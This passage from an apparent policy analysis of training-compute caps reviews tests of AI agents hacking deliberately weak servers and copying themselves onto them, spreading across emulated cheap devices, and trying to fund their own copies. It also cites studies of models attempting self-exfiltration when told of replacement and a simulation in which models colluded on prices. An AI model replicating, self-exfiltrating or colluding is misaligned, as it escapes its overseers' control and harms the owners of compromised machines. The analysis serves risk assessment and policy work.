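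In early trials, Yang and colleagues saw improvement level off at around $20 of searching, so they chose that budget. Independent searches started from scratch worked better than one long search.

### When a newer model takes over the harness

Some improvements carry over to other models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a harness found by Meta-Harness improved five models not used in the search by an average of 4.7 points on olympiad-level mathematics. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), four rounds of rewriting on three tasks helped on related tasks and with a new model, but not on unrelated ones.

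Other features lose their value when a stronger model arrives. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, but the same improved agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Vercel's cut from fifteen tools to two fits the same pattern, and elaborate harnesses also help less with software repair as models improve.

This kind of ageing affects new models more than old ones. A planning routine that a stronger model no longer needs is still useful to the weaker model it was built for. But commercial developers mostly tune their harnesses for their latest models, so someone still using an old model would gradually get less from shared updates and have to do more of the tuning alone. Yang and colleagues found that adaptations didn't transfer cleanly even between small models released around the same time, because the models failed in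 different ways.

### Growth that reaches only new models

Better training methods produce a different kind of growth, because they don't improve a model whose weights are already fixed. An older estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer median estimate of tenfold, and MIRI estimates 60-fold.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on which estimate is right. After three years at the tenfold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes 10^27 today, about 37 times as much as at the threefold rate. Some of the fastest catching up probably also relies on learning from the outputs of stronger models, and under a cap nobody could train new stronger models.

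The higher rates are hard to reconcile with the study of 7,000 models, which found that the best score reached with a given amount of pre-training changed little on four of six tests. If training had become ten times more efficient every year on all tasks, those scores should have risen. Progress may have been fast in mathematics and coding but slow on tests of knowledge. Replication mostly involves using computers, so the higher rates seem safer to use for it.

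### What has compounded, and for how long

With model weights held fixed, repeated improvements have clearly added up in two cases, over about two weeks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and up to two days in Evo-Bench. Both started from minimal harnesses and ended close to what human engineers had already built. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine gives direct evidence of compounding, and its 11-point advantage can't be separated from differences in cost. In Qwen Code's ordinary development over less than seven months, gains did not accumulate reliably.

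Gains should level off once most remaining failures are ones that no harness can fix. Where that ceiling lies for a given model is unknown, but Evo-Bench's results with more time suggest that short searches stop below it. A large team working for years, with good tests and increasingly capable AI improvers, might get well past today's human-built harnesses. The first sign of this is that AI-made harnesses already beat the human-built one by 3 points on the general agent tasks.

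Further training of an old base model falls between the two kinds of growth. Gains accumulated over Cursor's two rounds of training on Kimi K2.5, but such training changes the weights and uses compute that a treaty could count.

Each new model also combines the two kinds of growth. A model trained next year under the same cap would benefit from a year of improvements in training methods and could use much of the harness software that people and AI systems had written for its predecessors.

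## How close have tested agents come to copying themselves?

In controlled tests, open-weight models have broken into a server, copied themselves onto it and started the copy without human help in up to a third of the attempts they didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, although it installed a copy of a different model. The testers set up poorly defended machines, told the agents to make the copies, and counted an attempt as successful once the copy answered a request. None of these tests required an agent to obtain its own computers or to keep its copies running once people tried to stop them.

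### Tests of separate skills

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave twelve tasks to four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and the agents finished only the easiest. Their report is now mainly of historical interest, though its warning has aged better than its scores. They thought their results gave little assurance about a next generation of models with perhaps 100 times more effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more FLOP), unless someone tested the models partway through training.

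In 2025, Pan and colleagues, a team in China, tested whether agents could copy themselves onto a machine they already had access to, so the test measured only copying and setup. They counted an attempt as successful only if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions as the original. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, succeeded 70% of the time.

RepliBench tests a wider range of skills, but only separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, each of which tests one skill at several levels of difficulty. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running. That fits the expectation that agents do worst where errors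 are hard to see or undo.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent that only just reached that level on all four parts of replication would complete the whole sequence about 6% of the time with ten attempts at each part, and about once in 50,000 times with one attempt at each. A real agent would fall somewhere between, because it can retry a failed installation but can't keep using a closed account.

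The AI Security Institute has since reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures come from comparing newer models with older ones, so the rise is evidence of how fast the frontier moved but doesn't indicate how far a fixed model can improve.

### Breaking into a server and copying onto it

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined several steps of self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each agent, in a single instruction, to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests.

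| Model | Harness | Runs the model did not refuse | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Codex | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen Code | 25 of 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen Code | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen Code | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Palisade's own | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Palisade's own | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
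| Claude Opus 4.6 | Palisade's own | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Palisade's own | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Palisade's own | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Palisade's own | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals. Counting a refusal as a failure lowers Qwen3.6-27B to 27%, GPT-5.4 to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B to 7%. The higher figures are better for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, because someone who sets out to build a self-copying agent can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

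The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can break in and set up a model. Later copies wouldn't be expected to succeed at that rate, since Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the same target.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up and had it attack a new server with a different weakness. It succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. The targets differed from step to step, so the drop may reflect harder targets as much as any fault in the copies. In a stricter version, the agent that installed the copy also had to launch it against the next server. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B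 in 1 of 16.

Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and over 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, with no further human input. They stopped the chain while the last copy was still working. A single chain can't establish a success rate, but it shows that self-copying didn't depend on the simulated network used in the other runs.

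For copies to multiply, each has to produce more than one successor on average before it is shut down. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 suitable targets to replace itself, and at 33%, three. A suitable target has to meet demanding conditions. Each target in the test had one easy weakness and no defences, and even the smallest model that succeeded ran on a data-centre chip, an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The agents didn't have to search for such machines among millions of others, and nobody was trying to remove the copies.

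Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, described another prototype that August, a virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The virus runs a model on the chips of the computers it infects, and the model works out how to infect more. Clark attributed the result to open-weight models combined with a well-designed harness, with no need for an unusually strong model.

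### Where the runs failed

Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed most often between breaking into the server and copying the model. One agent broke in, then started a helper agent with an empty context to do the copying. Air and colleagues split the work this way so that the break-in wouldn't use up the context needed for copying. About 30 of the 47 runs gained full control of the server. The helper found the model's files, which were on the machine where the run had started, in only about 12 runs. Nine runs produced a working copy.

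Nearly half of the 38 failures came at the hand-over, a step that looks easy for a model able to break into a server. Information probably got lost there. Three-quarters of the runs that got past the hand-over went on to finish. If every run that gained control had got past it and then finished at the same rate, the success rate would have been about 48% instead of 19%. That estimate is optimistic, because the runs that failed at the hand-over may have been the weaker ones. But it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the harness, or from the fit between harness and model, and that 19% is a poor estimate of the most Qwen3.5-122B could do.

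Differences in harness also make the models harder to compare. The Claude and GPT models had enough context for the whole job, so each worked as a single agent with no hand-over. That may explain some of the gap between 81% and 19%. Avoiding the hand-over wasn't enough to succeed, though, since Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 used the same simple harness and scored 6% and zero. Because Air and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, their results can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

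### Spreading across cheap devices

Anthropic's researchers asked whether an agent could spread without data-centre chips. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported several experiments in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, and press coverage tended to treat them as a single experiment.

In one test, a model with 9 billion weights had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B and installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

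In another, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. People did the splitting, with no agent involved. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an agent run of 100,000 tokens would take three days. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried the alternative, a model small enough for one cheap computer. The model had 1 billion weights and was allowed to control three household devices, but it switched on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one person's trial on one evening, but it illustrates why a replicator on such hardware would have to pool several devices or wait for better small models.

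The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The researchers placed a self-copying program, directed by an AI model, on one machine. Its task was to reach the others and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth. With only five trials, the plausible range for its chance of reaching all eight is about 38% to 96%. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the cycle.

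Zhou and Freeman state two limitations of the test. The devices accepted connections without a login, so the results are an upper bound on success in the real world. The emulated devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it stayed on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each machine. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't have directed any further copying, so switching off the server would have ended the spread.

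This seems to conflict with Palisade's results, where Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of runs. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The results probably differ because installation was harder in Anthropic's test. Palisade's targets were servers with a powerful chip, the kind of machine developers usually run language models on, whereas Anthropic's were imitation consumer devices, and an agent had to repeat the job on all of them. A small model can apparently copy itself onto hardware that suits it and still fail on hardware that doesn't.

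Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, which they call a rough estimate. Even then the spread would be slow, because each copy would take a day or more, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. She also reports their comparison with Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes. An AI replicator of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. That is two and a half times the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, although two million boxes joined by home internet connections would be almost useless for training. Because models are large files, internet providers could notice devices sending gigabytes to others they normally have no contact with, then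 cut them off. To contain the spread, defenders would only have to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

### Notes inherited from earlier agents

Anthropic's experiment on memory is its most useful one for the question of a fixed model. Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware produces a long series of error messages. When an agent got stuck, the harness started a new agent with the same weights and gave it the previous agent's notes, including what that agent had tried, which errors it had encountered and what it had concluded. The experiment ran for six generations with Qwen3.5-9B.

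The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time, and 华尔街见闻 gives their range as 61% to 84%.

The reported success rates are for each generation. If each rate counts only that generation's own attempts, extra attempts can't explain the increase, because without notes every generation would have stayed near 45%. If the rates also count earlier generations' successes, extra attempts could explain it, since an agent with a 45% chance of success would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 83% of the time, even without notes. Comparing these agents with a group restarted the same number of times with blank notes would settle the question.

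The gain is plausible because notes can fix persistent failures. Once one agent has found a quirk of a device and written it down, the next agent knows about it. The simple memory that Khanal and colleagues tested helped none of their models on long tasks, but notes may work better for installation because error messages show fairly precisely what went wrong. The gain also matters more in a chain of installations than in a single one. At a 45% success rate per set-up, an agent would complete three in a row 9% of the time, compared with 59% of the time at an 84% success rate.

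The notes might not help with kinds of device that no earlier agent had encountered. If they held mostly facts about particular hardware, a spreading agent would benefit when it reached the same models of cheap device, but would have to start from scratch on others.

华尔街见闻 also reports that the researchers let Qwen3.5-9B ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice when it was stuck, but this didn't help. The small model apparently didn't understand its problem well enough to know what to ask. Yang and colleagues got large gains from a strong model helping a weak one, but in their work the strong model read the failure records itself and rewrote the harness. A stronger adviser therefore seems to do little for a capped model that has to ask for help itself.

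### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions the day after they came out. Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the research as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

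Kurtzer is right that Anthropic's agents did not replicate themselves, because the model doing the work never moved. Zhou and Freeman don't really dispute this. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Their claim is a forecast that depends on a trend in small models continuing.

The use of open machines in tests is a weaker objection now than it would have been a year earlier, because Palisade's agents had to break in and mostly succeeded. Air and colleagues found that all their models broke in at high rates, and that the large differences between models were in the steps that followed. But Palisade's targets were also easy, and nobody has published the same agents' success rate against a well-run server.

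Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it would try. The complaint that the agents were told to spread concerns propensity, on which Air and colleagues cite some evidence. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the harness researchers) found in 2025 that over half the models they tested attempted to replicate when put under operational pressure with access to a computing cluster. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced. For a cap, capability is the first concern, because a person can always tell an agent to replicate.

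### A review that calls the evidence speculative

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion than either Anthropic or Palisade. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to people losing control of AI. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole capability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

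They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative". Only two studies qualified, one giving weak evidence that the property exists and the other weak evidence that it doesn't. Most of the other properties, including strategic deception and reward hacking, were rated one step higher, "Weakly plausible". The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, so "Speculative" doesn't mean that replication is unlikely.

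The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, before any of the models that did well in Palisade's test. The new results would probably improve its rating for the ability to copy, since several models have now done it end to end under a clear measure of success. They would do less for the last criterion, whether findings would hold in the real world. No study in the review scored well on it, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that none can for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a replicating agent onto the internet.

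Companies have also loosened their commitments on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a threshold for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. A treaty that relied on developers to report this ability would need to restore some form of these commitments.

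### Which tests changed only the aids

Most comparisons in these tests are between different models. Only Anthropic's experiments with notes and with an adviser kept the model's weights fixed and changed the help the agent received.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, first and later generations | Model | Inherited notes | 45% to 61–84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, alone and with an adviser | Model | Access to Claude Opus 4.8 | No reported gain |
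| Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | Harness | Model | 6%, 16%, 81% |
| GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.4 | Harness | Model | 0%, 0%, 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B | Harness, chip, number of weights | Model | 0%, 13% |

The two experiments at the top cover only one step, setting up a model, so there is no direct measurement of how much a better harness helps a fixed model with the whole process. The lower rows show very large gains from new models, with Claude Opus rising from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart. On this evidence, new models, whose progress a cap is meant to slow, have contributed more than better harnesses so far. But only the gains from new models have been measured properly, and the hand-over failures suggest that ordinary harness work could have raised some of the lower scores considerably.

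### Would these models have fit under a cap?

Neither Palisade's results nor Anthropic's include a FLOP count. Pre-training compute can be roughly estimated as six FLOP per weight per training token. Meta reported using about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3.1 models, and Alibaba reported up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The estimates below for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 assume 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3, an assumption that could be off by a factor of two or more.

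Under that assumption, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a model with about 4.6 billion active weights per token. The "A3B" in a Qwen model's name means it has 3 billion active weights per token.

| Model | Active weights | Estimated pre-training FLOP | Under 10^24? | Part in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Probably | Copied itself, 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Probably | Never copied itself |
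| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7 × 10^23 | Probably | Installed by other models |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4 billion | 9 × 10^23 | Borderline | Ran on the TV boxes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 × 10^24 | Probably not | Set up models, 45% to 84% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 2 × 10^24 | Probably not | Copied itself, 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 3 × 10^24 | No | Copied itself, 70%, with access given |
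| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 6 × 10^24 | Probably not | Copied itself, 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Very probably not | Reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |
| GPT-4 | Unknown | 2 × 10^25 | No | 2023 tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later, GPT-5 and later | Unknown | Unknown | Very probably not | RepliBench, Palisade |

Qwen3.6-35B is the difficult case for a training-compute cap. If the estimate of its training compute is about right, a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP has already broken into an easy target, copied itself there and started the copy, in 4 of 31 attempts. It gained full control of the server in 81% of its runs, against 36% for the older model of the same size. The older model finished no copies, but that difference could still be luck. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, the newer one would get all four successes about 9% of the time.

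The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which in recent models can rival pre-training in compute, so the true total for Qwen3.6-35B may exceed the cap. It also leaves out any larger models whose outputs Alibaba used as training data, and a developer working under a cap might not have such models. On the other hand, the 13% result came from a single harness, and there is no sign that anyone had tuned it to this model for this task.

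## Could an agent built on a fixed model pay for its own operation?

Nobody has documented an agent that covered its full running costs for long without human help. After copying itself, an agent would still need a steady income and enough new copies to replace the ones people shut down. Agents have become much better at paid work since late 2025, but in most comparisons the model and the harness changed together, so it is hard to tell how much a better harness alone would improve an older model's performance.

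### The break-even condition

Suppose a client pays an agent only for acceptable work. The agent makes money on average if

p × R > c,

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, R is the payment, and c is the cost of an attempt, whether it succeeds or not. If a task pays $50 and an attempt costs $4, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 8%. At 5% it loses $1.50 per attempt, and at 12% it gains $2. A modest improvement in the harness can therefore turn a loss into a profit. On coding benchmarks, replacing a crude harness has often added more than the seven points in this example, though replacing a competent one usually adds less.

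A harness can also help by cutting costs. If it cut the cost per attempt from $4 to $2, the agent with a 5% success rate would make an average profit of 50 cents per attempt. Savings of that size are plausible, given how much token use varied between the harnesses Vats and Golev compared. But if retries and reviews raise the success rate from 5% to 12% and double the cost to $8, the agent's average loss grows from $1.50 to $2 per attempt.

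The average success rate matters less if the agent can choose its jobs. Many failures persist however often an agent tries, so a 5% average may mean that it always succeeds at the same one job in twenty and fails at the rest. If it could reject half of the hopeless jobs at no cost, its success rate on the jobs it attempted would rise to 9.5%, and it would earn about 76 cents per attempt.

Idle time reduces the agent's profit. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model pays rent on a chip even when it has no work. At $2 an hour, that is $48 a day. If each attempt takes two hours, which gives the example's cost of $4, the agent can make 12 attempts a day. With a 12% success rate, it takes in $72 and keeps $24. It has to work 16 hours a day to cover the rent, and finding that much work may be harder than doing it.

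### The survival condition

The population of copies grows if each copy creates more than one successor on average. That average is the rate at which a copy creates successors multiplied by its mean life. At 0.1 successors a day, a population with a mean life of 8 days averages 0.8 successors per copy and dies out, while one with a mean life of 12 days averages 1.2 and grows.

If the risk of shutdown is the same every day, the first population halves about every four weeks and the second doubles about every six. Even the second population can die out through early bad luck. If a single copy founds 1.2 successors on average, its line has an 83% chance of eventually dying out. With ten initial copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is 16%. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently.

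For a profitable agent, the two conditions are the same, because its profits pay for its successors. In Palisade's chain of copies, each move to a new machine took less than an hour on average, so money would probably limit such an agent more than copying speed would. Suppose starting a copy costs $240, or five days' rent, and the agent in the example always has work.

| Success rate | Daily profit | Successors per day | Mean life needed for growth |
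|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0 | 0 | Growth impossible |
| 10% | $12 | 0.05 | Over 20 days |
| 12% | $24 | 0.10 | Over 10 days |
| 14% | $36 | 0.15 | Over 6.7 days |

An improvement from 12% to 14% would be too small to show up on many benchmarks, but here it raises the growth rate by half, because the rent stays the same and all the extra income can go to new copies. A small fall in prices lowers the growth rate just as much.

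### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on whether agents can earn money. It collects 240 projects, such as product designs, videos and data analysis, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was $632.60. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

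In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so Manus succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that runs the index with Scale AI. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

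Very little of this rise can be confidently credited to harnesses. In the one comparison that kept the model fixed, GPT-5 succeeded on four projects (1.7%) in a command-line harness and two (0.8%) in one that let it operate a desktop computer. Between October 2025 and July 2026, both the models and the harnesses changed. The Center for AI Safety switched to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let the agents use graphical programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The Center found this critic especially useful but gave no scores without it. The later jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably came mostly from the model, since the Center had by then settled on one harness for each developer's models, but Anthropic's table doesn't break the gain down.

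The failures in the first round suggest that a better harness could have helped. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. A harness that opened every file and compared it with the instructions could catch many of these problems. It would help less with the 45.6% of submissions that were of poor quality.

The July tests also capped spending on each project, which allows a rough check of the break-even condition. The table multiplies each success rate by two possible payments, the average for all projects and the average for the six that Manus completed (about $290).

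| Model | Success rate | Spending cap | Expected payment at $633 | Expected payment at $290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Not given | $261 | $120 |

The caps overstate the costs because the Center set them high enough that most projects would finish below them. Even so, Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 but had three times the cap, so it may have been less profitable. Fable 5.2 would very likely make money if clients paid the average price, and might at the lower price.

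These figures are too favourable because the agent doesn't have to find its own jobs. The freelancers who supplied the projects had already completed 89 jobs on average, and a new seller without a record would struggle to win the same work. The index also excludes projects that require talking to the client. Real work for a single employer may be harder still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

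Agents also seem to have difficulty choosing the right jobs. The Center built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept a piece of work, and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one typical mistake, it accepted a project in which GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. An agent that relied on such a judge to decide what to submit would deliver a lot of unacceptable work, and clients would soon stop hiring it.

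None of these models would plausibly fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A model that did would probably have the best chance of paying for itself by doing narrow, repetitive work. Yang and colleagues' small Gemma model, in its tailored harness, cost 7 cents per case, so a job that pays a dollar would break even at a success rate of 7%. However, other people can build the same harness, and the price of such work would probably fall quickly.

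### Shops run by agents

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions for months. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine, and some runs broke down badly. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent tried to stock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived. It then declared the business closed and sent emails protesting the continuing fees.

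Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which built both tests, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in that year. In a version with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The $63,000 and $11,182 figures aren't directly comparable, because competition lowers what any one machine can earn.

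Researchers have since simulated larger businesses, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests in which agents run a supermarket, a cross-border shop or several online stores. Success in these simulations is only a rough guide to real earnings, and single runs can mislead. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that identical agents can get different results in the Vending-Bench tests because language models write the suppliers' replies.

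Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried real shops. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. In a second phase later that year, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By then Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but it had also given the agent customer records, a web browser, a display of each item's cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

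According to Anthropic's December 2025 report on *Project Vend*, one of the most effective changes to the harness was instructing the agent to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. This led to higher prices and more realistic promises. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributed this partly to both agents using the same model and so sharing its weaknesses. Some of the improvement also came from the customers, as staff had grown tired of pressing the shop for bargains.

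The harness changes therefore probably explain a good part of the gain, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the new models. The shop also depended on people, who approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents got into trouble. Andon Labs had a similar arrangement for the seven machines it had installed by August 2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company might help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

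Agents have done worse when dealing with strangers. A machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers while human staff serve customers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Slashdot and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* both reported that the shop was losing money in September 2026.

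A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona comes closest to a direct test of the break-even condition. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café takes in. An online agent would avoid the cost of rent and staff, but it would still need customers, and better software doesn't necessarily attract them.

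### Agents told to support themselves

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an agent that sells work online, pays its own bills and uses the money left over to start copies of itself. In the paper's diagram, the agent earns $5 from work such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. If the $0.75 is the cost of one attempt, the agent would need to succeed 15% of the time to break even. These figures are illustrative, and the published evidence from real attempts is mostly anecdotes from the agents' owners.

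The most optimistic account is *I gave my AI agent $50*, in which an owner reports that an agent set out to earn $750 for its own computer and succeeded. The owner's publicity helped. On its first day, the agent made $3.55 from one person who chose to pay for a free set of AI prompts. The next day, a Reddit post by the owner drew more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose from 43 to 156. People were probably paying partly for the novelty of the story, so a thousandth copy with the same plan would not have such an audience.

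The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, reports a much worse result. The agent had a computing budget of $30 a day and spent $2,370 in 79 days, but it earned only $50. All five of its ways to earn money failed within 40 days. One platform suspended its account, another imposed limits that made posting impractical, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid. These failures came from a lack of access and demand. A cheaper harness would have reduced the losses, but even a 90% cut in spending would have left the agent far short of breaking even.

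### What better engineering does not remove

Neither retries nor a skill file can give an agent a legal identity, which it may need to pass an identity check. A person or company also normally has to own the account used for payments. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) reviewed 40 agent products already in use and found that they typically stopped operating autonomously when information wasn't machine-readable, they lacked credentials, or a payment needed a human.

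These barriers may not last. PitchBook presents them as business opportunities, and every service that lets agents hold credentials or make payments also helps agents with no owner, including those built on old models. A person can also bypass the barriers by opening accounts and handing them to an agent. That agent wouldn't meet the strict definition of autonomous replication, but once it was earning money, it could be nearly as hard to control as one that did.

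Competition can lower the payment in the break-even formula. Mazeika and colleagues measure this as autoflation, the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of projects when the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each one. Suppose a rival agent also pays $4 per attempt but succeeds 12% of the time. It profits at any price above about $33, whereas an agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs more than $40. At $35, the rival gains 20 cents per attempt on average and the weaker agent loses 50 cents.

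Improvements to open-source harnesses help agents on both older and newer models, so they can lower the price of the work as fast as they raise the weaker agent's success rate. An agent on a fixed model would therefore find it harder to cover its operating costs as newer models appeared. A training-compute cap would slow the arrival of those models, which might unintentionally leave more paid work for agents on old ones.

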